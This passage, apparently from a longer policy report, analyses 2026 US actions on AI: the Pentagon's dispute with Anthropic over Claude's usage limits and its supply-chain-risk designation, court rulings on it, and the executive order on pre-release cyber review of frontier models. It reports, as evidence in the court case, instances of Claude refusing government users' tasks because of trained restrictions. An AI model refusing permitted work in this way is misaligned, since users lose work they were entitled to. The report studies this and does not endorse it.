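The case supports only one lesson, that officials can strike a bargain with particular companies first and turn it into a general rule afterwards. They reused the basic design of the 15% arrangement for the H200 at a higher rate, then published terms that other companies could use, although the 15% arrangement itself did not become a general rule. Exporters that had no part in the talks could now read the conditions, and importers could find out the charge in advance. BIS expected the new policy to add about 100 licence applications a year.

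Officials kept considerable discretion, because an applicant that meets the conditions gets a case-by-case review, not a licence. The Information reported that Kessler had pressed BIS staff to approve H200 sales faster, citing three people with knowledge of the matter (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). The proclamation also left room to widen or end the tariff after an update due by 1 July 2026, according to MLex's *US imposes 25 percent tariffs on certain semiconductor chips* (2026).

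## The Pentagon's contract dispute with Anthropic

The government controlled Nvidia's and AMD's access to a foreign market, but it was Anthropic's customer, and their dispute began over a clause in a supply contract. From autumn 2025 to March 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic negotiated over what the military may do with Claude, Anthropic's family of models. They failed to agree, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. Two federal courts have since ruled on that decision, with opposite results.

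### How a purchase contract came to carry safety conditions

Congress has passed no general law on how the armed forces may use frontier models. Existing law on surveillance and armed conflict applies, as do the Pentagon's own policies. The stricter limits in this dispute came from Anthropic's usage policy, the terms customers accept when they buy access to Claude.

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) explains how these terms worked. Anthropic trains the commercial version of Claude to follow certain values, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and forbids some uses by contract. The Pentagon used a special version, Claude Gov, with much lighter safeguards. Its monitoring system recorded risk scores but could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores.

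The contractual limits were looser too. By January 2026 they allowed military users to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

These two prohibitions were only promises, which made them a fairly weak safeguard. Anthropic could not read what military users typed or switch the model off, so it might never have learned of a breach. The dispute seems to have been less about any planned operation than about whether a supplier may set such terms at all.

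### What each side wanted

During talks in autumn 2025 about putting Claude on its GenAI.mil platform, the Pentagon demanded a clause letting it, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made this general policy in a memorandum telling officials to include "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services, though each supplier still had to agree to it.

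Anthropic agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions. Claude was not to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or operate fully autonomous weapons. The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gives the example of a weapon in which a model, by itself, identifies a target, determines that the conditions for an attack are met and launches the strike.

The Pentagon's best argument concerns who decides what the military may do. Congress and elected officials already set limits, and a contractual limit adds a second set of rules that a private company helps to interpret. "Mass surveillance" has no agreed boundary, so an officer in a hurry may not know whether a task is allowed. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would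 have to call them in real time to get an exception. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, but a commander would have good reason to dislike it. The Pentagon also said that it did not intend to use Claude for either of the purposes Anthropic's terms prohibited, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the terms would have restricted the Pentagon little in practice, and it objected mainly on principle.

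Anthropic had a different argument for each exclusion. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons, given the consequences of a mistake. A manufacturer usually knows more than its customer about how a product fails, and it seems reasonable for the manufacturer not to sell the product for uses where a failure could kill the wrong people.

Anthropic argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, an agency could lawfully buy location records on millions of Americans. It could never pay enough analysts to study them all, but an AI model could do it cheaply. A contract clause permitting all lawful uses would allow this analysis, even though Congress may never have considered it.

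One objection is that Congress should fix such a gap, and that a term in one supplier's contract does little if a competitor will sell without it. Anthropic answered that it did not want to make military decisions, only to stay out of two kinds of work, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. This is a good answer when other suppliers are available. But the German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic was the only AI company cleared for confidential military use before the dispute, so for a time its refusal constrained the Pentagon more than an ordinary vendor's would have.

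### From the first contracts to the breakdown

The government and Anthropic had good relations in 2025. The Pentagon's security agency gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, and in August the General Services Administration agreed to make Claude available to all three branches of government. The usage restrictions were in force when officials made these decisions, and the government's records contain no mention of a supply chain concern before the end of February 2026.

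Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses from 4 December to 4 March. Lin described these talks as respectful, but both sides were also arguing in public. Amodei published a long essay in January calling for firm limits on using AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and gave The New York Times an interview on the subject in February. News reports quoted Hegseth saying the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

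When the two sides met on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to allow all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to reconcile treating Claude as too dangerous for military systems with forcing Anthropic to supply it because it is too important to do without.

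Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, apparently more than an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Pentagon and some other agencies would have six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered the designation and added that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic".

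Negotiations continued after Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day, Michael sent Amodei new draft language with the comment "I think we are very close here", but they did not reach a deal.

### OpenAI's agreement

Within hours of Hegseth's post, OpenAI announced that it would supply its models to the Pentagon. It published parts of the contract the next day. After criticism from users and some of its staff, it announced stronger language on surveillance in early March.

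| | Pentagon's demand | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful uses | Most uses, with two exclusions | All lawful purposes |
| Autonomous weapons | No extra limit | No lethal autonomous warfare | The model may not independently direct weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No extra limit | No mass surveillance of Americans | At first, compliance with existing law; from March, no intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data |
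| Supplier's own safeguards | Not the main dispute | Monitoring that cannot block a request | OpenAI keeps control of its safety systems |

OpenAI accepted weaker limits on weapons than Anthropic had asked for. The weapons clause in its contract prohibits only what other rules already prohibit, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" without banning fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI maintained that the contract fixes the rules as they stood at signing. That would stop the Pentagon from weakening the limit by rewriting its directive, but the directive would still not ban fully autonomous weapons.

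The gap on surveillance is smaller. The March wording covers any intentional domestic surveillance, which in one respect is broader than Anthropic's "mass" surveillance. But it also refers to existing law, and the word "intentionally" could allow an agency to collect data on Americans while looking for something else.

The Pentagon may have preferred OpenAI's terms because they mostly restate the law, which would let officials say they had not given a private company a veto. In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei instead wrote that the Pentagon disfavoured Anthropic for not supporting Trump and for supporting AI regulation. He also called OpenAI's agreed safety layer "safety theater". His account needs some caution because he was writing about a direct competitor hours after losing a customer to it.

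The last row of the table is awkward for the government's later legal argument that Claude might fail to perform a task in the middle of an operation. Safety systems run by a supplier could cause the same problem, perhaps more easily than Claude Gov's monitoring, which could not intervene.

### One designation under two statutes

Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts on 9 March, as its brief to the D.C. Circuit explained (Anthropic, 2026). The laws look similar, but some of their differences proved important.

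| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence authorisation act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously adding unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
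| What it protects | National security systems | Covered information technology |
| Notice to the supplier | The statute requires none in advance | Advance notice and a chance to respond, unless urgent security needs justify a delay |
| Court | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
| Result | Lin struck the designation down on 27 August 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upheld it on 25 September 2026 |

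Under both laws the official must find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available".

Neither law reaches as far as Hegseth's post did. Government lawyers told the California court that the section 3252 designation did not stop military contractors from using Claude in their other work, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The lawyers said it did not even stop contractors from using Claude under an ordinary licence to write software for a national security system, although the Pentagon could forbid that by other means.

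### The Northern California case

On 26 March, Lin temporarily blocked the designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. She wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) delayed the injunction by seven days and left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and switch to other suppliers. The government appealed to the Ninth Circuit but did not ask for an emergency stay.

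On 27 August Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on most of its claims. On free speech, Anthropic had to show that its public statements were a substantial reason for the government's actions, and the government then had to show that it would have acted the same way without them. Lin relied heavily on what officials had written. Hegseth had accused the company of "a master class in arrogance". Michael, in his four-page memorandum of 2 March, the government's only written rationale, had listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Lin was not persuaded, partly because officials had accepted the same restrictions for two years without calling them a danger.

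The government could not support most of the technical part of its case. Michael warned in his memorandum that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that a delivered model does not change, that the company cannot access it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government offered no rebuttal and instead argued that Anthropic might "poison" a future version, while conceding that Claude itself was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin concluded that the only factor unique to Anthropic was officials' distrust of the company.

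Lin also found that section 3252 covers hidden attacks, and that a supplier does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its letters to Congress did not discuss less intrusive measures. Its regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. Lin held that the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process required the government to warn Anthropic and hear its reply before acting, since nobody had shown that the matter was urgent.

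The government conceded that no statute supported the order requiring military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic. Hegseth had still not withdrawn the order six months later.

The government argued that the less intrusive step of ending its own contracts would not keep Claude out of military systems, because other contractors could bring it in. Lin noted that Michael never raised this problem in his memorandum, and that ordinary procurement rules restrict subcontracts with companies the government has barred. Her second point is open to question because the rule she cited exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which might include the ordinary version of Claude.

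Anthropic lost one major claim, that Trump had no power at all to order agencies to stop using its products, because Lin found too little legal support for it. The ruling therefore leaves open whether a president could impose a similar ban for lawful reasons and with proper procedure.

### The D.C. Circuit case

The appeals court in Washington was less sympathetic from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while the case proceeded. In the order, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during an active conflict (the United States was then at war with Iran).

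At the 19 May hearing, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI models and the government's distrust of the vendor might be enough to justify the supply-risk designation, while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson sharply criticized Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On 3 June the Pentagon reconsidered the designation and reaffirmed it. Foretek (2026), in *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*, reported that the company filed a second petition against that decision, and the court combined the two.

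On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. Katsas wrote the opinion and Henderson dissented. Anthropic had argued that the designation was arbitrary, went beyond the statute and violated the Constitution.

Katsas found ample support for the view that Claude might not perform as the military needed. Anthropic says it trains restrictions into the model. Those restrictions had stopped Claude from completing tasks for government users more than once. The two sides had also recently disagreed about whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an operation abroad. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

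This is a better argument than the one about remote control. A model can refuse a task because of its training even if its maker has no access to it, so Lin's findings about access do not fully answer it. But the incidents look minor in her account of the record. The refusals that the government cited occurred when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The disagreement about the overseas operation started when an unnamed Anthropic executive made a remark to another vendor. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

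Applying the statute to refusals also takes some stretching, because it refers to a risk that someone may "sabotage" or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's words point to different threats. The majority has one textual advantage over the government's position in California, because section 4713 refers to "any person" and so doesn't require an adversary.

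The two courts disagreed more directly on the constitutional questions. Katsas held that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not because of its support for AI regulation. He also held that prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision afterwards were enough for due process.

Michael's memorandum partly supports both readings of the motive. It lists four reasons for the increased risk: the restrictive terms, the supposed demand for an approval role, the hostile press and the questions about the operation. Only the hostile press is plainly about public speech, though Lin treated it as the main reason. The courts were also judging different acts. Lin had to consider a government-wide ban and a boycott, both announced in angry posts. Those are much harder to defend as procurement decisions than the Pentagon's exclusion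 of a product from its own supply chain.

### The position in December 2026

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The petition was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample, but the panel was divided and another federal judge has rejected much of the government's account.

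The section 4713 designation, in effect since March, allows the Pentagon to refuse contracts with Anthropic and to exclude it from subcontracts for Pentagon work. The rehearing request does not suspend the designation. Lin's judgment removed the section 3252 designation and stopped the agencies from carrying out Trump's ban and Hegseth's boycott order. Anthropic can therefore still sell to civilian agencies, and to military contractors for their non-Pentagon work. The Ninth Circuit appeal concerned only the March injunction, and both sides had asked that court to wait for the ruling in Washington.

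### Leverage beyond the contract

The Pentagon's direct business with Anthropic was small compared with the revenue officials could threaten. The July 2025 agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a $2 billion loss would be twenty times the contract's yearly value. Unlike an ordinary buyer, which can only withhold its own money, the Pentagon could also scare away Anthropic's other customers.

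More than a hundred business customers quickly contacted Anthropic with doubts about staying with it. A partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year replaced Claude with a competing model on a non-military project for the Food and Drug Administration. The estimate of billions comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in a high figure, and the government pointed out that the company's revenue grew in the spring. Lin gave that growth little weight because her injunction was already in force by then.

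The boycott order put pressure on contractors even though it had no legal basis. For almost four weeks, until the injunction, they had to choose between ignoring the Secretary of War and dropping a supplier. Several law firms suggested that clients reconsider their ties to Anthropic. As Lin observed, the Pentagon could also have enforced the order quietly by giving future contracts to companies that obeyed it. A contractor that lost a bid for this reason would have had trouble proving it.

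Lin thought the public announcements were most plausibly meant as an example to other AI companies and contractors. There is little direct evidence that those companies were deterred, and most of it comes from briefs supporting Anthropic, including one in which 38 employees of major AI companies warned of a chilling effect on professional debate. OpenAI's agreement may be better evidence of what a rival could learn from the dispute. OpenAI obtained some written limits without a long public fight by tying them to existing law. But labs that want limits stricter than the law now know how the Pentagon may respond if they insist.

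Anthropic also had leverage over the Pentagon. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to remove Claude, and Hegseth probably would not have mentioned the Defense Production Act if the model had been easy to replace. In April, Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos, a new model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, and news reports said that the National Security Agency had begun to use it. The threats also failed to make Anthropic drop either of its exclusions. But the company's leverage gave it little protection from other departments, and in June the Commerce Department used export controls against its newest models.

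If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, the next supplier will negotiate from a weaker position. If it refused a term that a department considers essential, the department could use the refusal as part of its case that the supplier is a national security risk. The supplier would therefore have to consider, for each clause, whether refusing it might end all its work for that department. CCIA, a technology trade association that filed a brief for Anthropic, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens the definition of a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand.

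## The June 2026 executive order and its unpublished framework

In April 2026, while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court, it announced a model that it considered better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. Officials began planning an arrangement for the whole industry. They produced a public executive order and a framework for carrying it out, which they have refused to release.

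### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos Preview, on 7 April. The company had spent several weeks using it to look for zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that a program's developers do not know about. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of them, including some in every major operating system and web browser. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another flaw was in a line of video software code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic added that Mythos Preview found nearly all of these flaws, and developed many ways to exploit them, without human guidance.

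Anthropic did not plan a general release. Under Project Glasswing it gave the model to 11 partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits. Anthropic wanted defenders to repair as many flaws as possible before less careful developers had similar models.

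The plan was sensible, but it let a private company decide which banks and software firms got a head start. Anthropic was discussing the model's capabilities with U.S. officials, and the White House reportedly opposed extending access to more organisations. Each additional user makes theft or misuse a little more likely, but organisations without access have to wait longer to find their own flaws. The executive order later gave the government a role in deciding who gets early access.

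### From 90 days to 30

Around the end of April, White House officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on their early plans. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), which cited The New York Times, some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block their release. The White House cyber office was separately working on a plan for the Pentagon to test models before federal, state and local governments used them.

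Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but called off the ceremony. The Next Web reported that he was worried the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". Mitchell (2026) wrote in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* that Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, who had by then left his job as White House AI adviser, and from other technology leaders.

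Tom's Hardware noted that the draft Trump rejected gave the government up to 90 days with a new model, while the order he signed on 2 June gives it up to 30. The Next Web described the earlier review as mandatory, but the leaked draft reportedly already called the process voluntary and was otherwise almost the same as the final text. If that is right, the industry's objections changed little besides cutting the maximum review period by 60 days.

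Officials were still discussing the legal basis after the cancelled ceremony. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises a list of withheld records that the government had to produce in a lawsuit over the framework's text. The list includes a draft of the order dated 24 May, with a discussion of legal authorities between the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on what the law allows. When asked for records of the framework's legal authority, the government pointed to this draft but withheld it in full, so the public still doesn't know which powers officials thought they were using.

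### How the order works

The order itself, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), takes up three pages. Section 3 deals with new models and sets out roughly the following process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop classified benchmarks to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities".
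2. The director of the NSA decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting CISA, the National Cyber Director and others.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing qualifies.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before the date on which it intends to supply the model to "other trusted partners".
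5. The developer and the government together select those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The order does not require developers to take any of these steps. Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners. Many summaries, including *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), count them back from public release instead. Under the order's text, a lab that plans to give its partners a model on 1 October could give officials access on 1 September. If the partners then have the model to themselves for three weeks, the public gets it on 22 October, 51 days after the government did. The order doesn't limit how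 long the partners' stage can last, or explain how to count the days if a lab skips that stage and releases the model to everyone at once.

The order is also vague about how the government will use its access. Section 3 requires benchmarks, but the clause on the 30 days provides only for "access", subject to rules on confidentiality, security and use. Officials could test the model for dangers or use it to find flaws in the government's own systems. The second use would fit the order's other aims, since an earlier section directs officials to help agencies, rural hospitals and community banks get covered frontier models where appropriate. A lab might be comfortable with one use but not the other.

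The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) noted that an intelligence agency, the NSA, makes the final determination, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA is a reasonable choice for judging hacking ability, because its staff know from classified work which attacks matter, but it is not used to explaining its decisions to companies. The order tells officials to share assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a lab may not learn how close its next model is to the threshold. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts this with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying systems are public.

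The benchmarks cover only cyber capabilities, so under the order's wording, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

### GOLD EAGLE

A model that finds thousands of flaws creates work for the people who have to fix them. Several organisations may scan the same program and report the same flaw to the same few volunteers. The order therefore told the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse within 30 days, together with the NSA, CISA, the National Cyber Director and any companies willing to join. The clearinghouse, called GOLD EAGLE, is to coordinate the scanning, check that reported flaws are real, decide which ones to fix first and help distribute the patches.

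Anthropic had written in April that an independent body with public and private members might be the best home for such work in the medium term. GOLD EAGLE has both, but a government department leads it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget, and warned that a central collection of model details and cyber-threat data would be an attractive target for attackers.

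GOLD EAGLE may also depend on Congress more than the rest of the order does. Protect Democracy, the nonprofit suing for the framework, says in its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) that the government considers certain statutory protections necessary for GOLD EAGLE. Congress had to decide by 30 September whether to renew them. They are probably those of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from some lawsuits over threat information they share. Without that protection, a company's lawyers might well advise it not to participate. The terms of participation are not public, and no record on the government's list of withheld records is described as containing them.

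### What is known about the framework

The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework through which developers would take part. A White House official confirmed on 3 August that they had met the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The government's list of withheld records describes the framework as a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated 31 July.

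Most of what has been reported about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended or heard about White House briefings on 4 August. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) has the fullest account. The table separates these reports from what officials have confirmed.

| Question | Confirmed by the order or by officials | Reported from unnamed sources | Not public |
|---|---|---|---|
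| Which models? | Those above a classified cyber threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks; open models exempt | The threshold, and which models are above it |
| Which developers? | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI commented on a draft; talks included "many more" companies | Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller companies attended a briefing | A list of participants |
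| What does a lab hand over? | Access for up to 30 days | A version as close as possible to the public release | When the 30 days start, and whether officials can extend them |
| How is the model protected? | Rules on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property | High-security storage, limits on employees' access, detailed logs | The wording of the rules |
| Who else gets early access? | Trusted partners, drawn from labs' customer lists | Nothing definite | Names, criteria, and whether foreign governments qualify |
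| What if a lab declines? | The order creates no licensing requirement | Nothing definite | Any consequences |

The reported definition of a covered model is broader than the order's, because "national security risks" could include biological weapons, while the order mentions only cyber capabilities. Axios's sources also said the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". If they described the text accurately, officials have a lot of discretion to decide case by case which models are covered.

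The exemption for open models, whose weights anyone can download, is surprising on security grounds. A lab can withdraw a closed model or add safeguards later, but it can't recall an open one, so the argument for checking before release is stronger for open models. One argument for the exemption is that the best open models come from China, where developers are unlikely to submit them to the NSA, so a review would mostly slow down their American competitors. Nvidia, a leading U.S. developer of open models, also had access to the people making the decision. *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive at the time, met Trump, Lutnick and Bessent the week before the briefings. Nobody has shown that the meetings led to the exemption, and Mitchell's sources said officials might still include open models in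 the framework.

The withheld records also give some idea of how the government chooses trusted partners. They include 28 communications to AI labs, dated from 25 June to 17 September, naming partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. The government argued that it could not disclose the names because they came from confidential customer lists that labs had submitted to ONCD. So labs seem to propose some of their customers for officials to approve. An organisation that isn't already a customer, such as a small security firm or a university, may have no way to apply. The first communication is more than a month older than the framework, so officials were evidently clearing partners before they had finished the rules for doing so.

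*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) put the number of approved organisations at roughly 100 in early August and called the list potentially the most consequential part of the process. Early access to a model like Mythos is valuable, and the selection criteria are secret. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* gives the hypothetical example of an administration that approves access for the Republican National Committee but not the Democratic National Committee before an election. There is no evidence of anything like this, but the public would have trouble finding out if it happened.

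Allied governments don't know whether they can be trusted partners either. When asked, the European Union declined to comment and the United Kingdom did not respond, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The question matters most to the UK AI Security Institute, which tested GPT-5.5 before its release. If labs may share a covered model only with partners that the U.S. government has cleared, the institute would need American permission to continue that work. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed sharing with foreign governments as unresolved.

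### The case for secrecy

According to Mitchell, officials have defended the secrecy by citing national security and by saying that the document is still changing. The national security argument has some force for the benchmarks, because a foreign government that knew the tests would learn which attacks the NSA worries about, and a lab that knew them could train a model to score just below the threshold. It is weaker for the rest of the document. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, accepted that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but told Mitchell that there is "no good reason to hide how the program works". The argument that the document is still changing is not very convincing, since agencies regularly revise published guidance.

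The government may also have changed its position on whether the framework is classified. The order classifies the benchmarks but not the framework. In August the White House official told Axios that just because something is unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast" it, which suggests that at least part of the framework was unclassified. In October the government withheld all seven pages, partly under an exemption that applies only to properly classified information. The government may have classified the document after the official spoke to Axios, or the official may have been imprecise.

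Export controls offer a possible compromise. De Mooy points out that for decades the government has published technical thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods classified. An equivalent for AI might be a public list of the capabilities that trigger a review, or a published amount of training computation above which a developer should expect one. De Mooy acknowledges that computation is an imperfect measure because a lab can improve a model considerably after the main training run at little cost. But even a rough public criterion would let a company plan for a review.

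In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, criticising both the secrecy and the lack of obligation.

### How voluntary is it?

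In the order, the administration calls the framework voluntary and disclaims any licensing requirement. The order contains no penalty and opens by rejecting "overly burdensome regulation". The law firm Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) describes it as "light-touch", and the Congressional Research Service saw it as continuing a largely voluntary federal approach. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described the accord six companies signed in September as more of the same self-regulation.

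Critics argue that the order's wording no longer matters much. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the order "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" and cites the events that followed. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic's newest models offline. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Adam Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, concedes that no single step creates a licensing system and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system because every lab now knows what officials can do to a company that displeases them.

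Conner calls these events a "stark contradiction" of the order's disclaimer, which goes too far as a reading of the text. The disclaimer covers only what section 3 authorises, and a later clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. Commerce could therefore restrict a model under export-control law without contradicting the order. But this also means the disclaimer gives developers little protection, since the government can use an existing licensing power to similar effect without creating a new one.

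The June letter is also weaker evidence of coercion than critics suggest. Showing that the framework is involuntary would require a lab that suffered for declining a review. Anthropic doesn't fit because it had long cooperated with government testers. Meta comes closer because it held out against a testing agreement with CAISI, but it apparently suffered no penalty.

The term "de facto licensing" may overstate the protection that the order gives developers. A company with a licence normally knows that it may operate, and can object if officials revoke the licence without a reason. The order states that it creates no enforceable rights. A lab could give the NSA its full 30 days, fix every problem that officials raised, and still receive an export-control letter the day after launch.

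The framework is also hard to call voluntary because a company can hardly volunteer for something it can't read. Semafor reported industry concerns that firms left out of the August briefings might not opt in because they knew too little. Even some of those who attended thought they had received little guidance, according to Mitchell's sources. A start-up whose model unexpectedly scores well on a hacking benchmark may not know whom to ask about the rules, unlike a large lab with staff in Washington.

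Some observers think the order was a sound step but should have gone further. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that a government benchmark that can detect when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold is a stronger basis for review than Biden's 2023 order provided. It also argues that officials built most of what a workable mandatory system would need, then promised not to use it for one. The Congressional Research Service noted that a voluntary system could fail if a major developer declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risks.

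These opposing criticisms are compatible. A determined lab could refuse the review, as those who want a mandatory system fear, while a more cautious one complies with demands that have no legal basis. De Mooy, who considers pre-release review reasonable in principle, would address part of the problem with a time limit. Once it passed, the lab could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and gave their reasons. This would help developers tell when a request had become an order.

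The best evidence that the framework is voluntary would be a lab releasing a covered model without a review and facing no reprisal. Because the threshold and the list of participants are secret, outsiders might not recognise such a case even if it had already happened.

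## The export-control letter to Anthropic

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreign nationals access to its two newest models. Anthropic had no quick way to tell which of its users were foreign, so it turned both models off for everyone. The controls lasted 18 days. Commerce lifted them after Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and made promises that also covered future models.

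### From the launch to the shutdown

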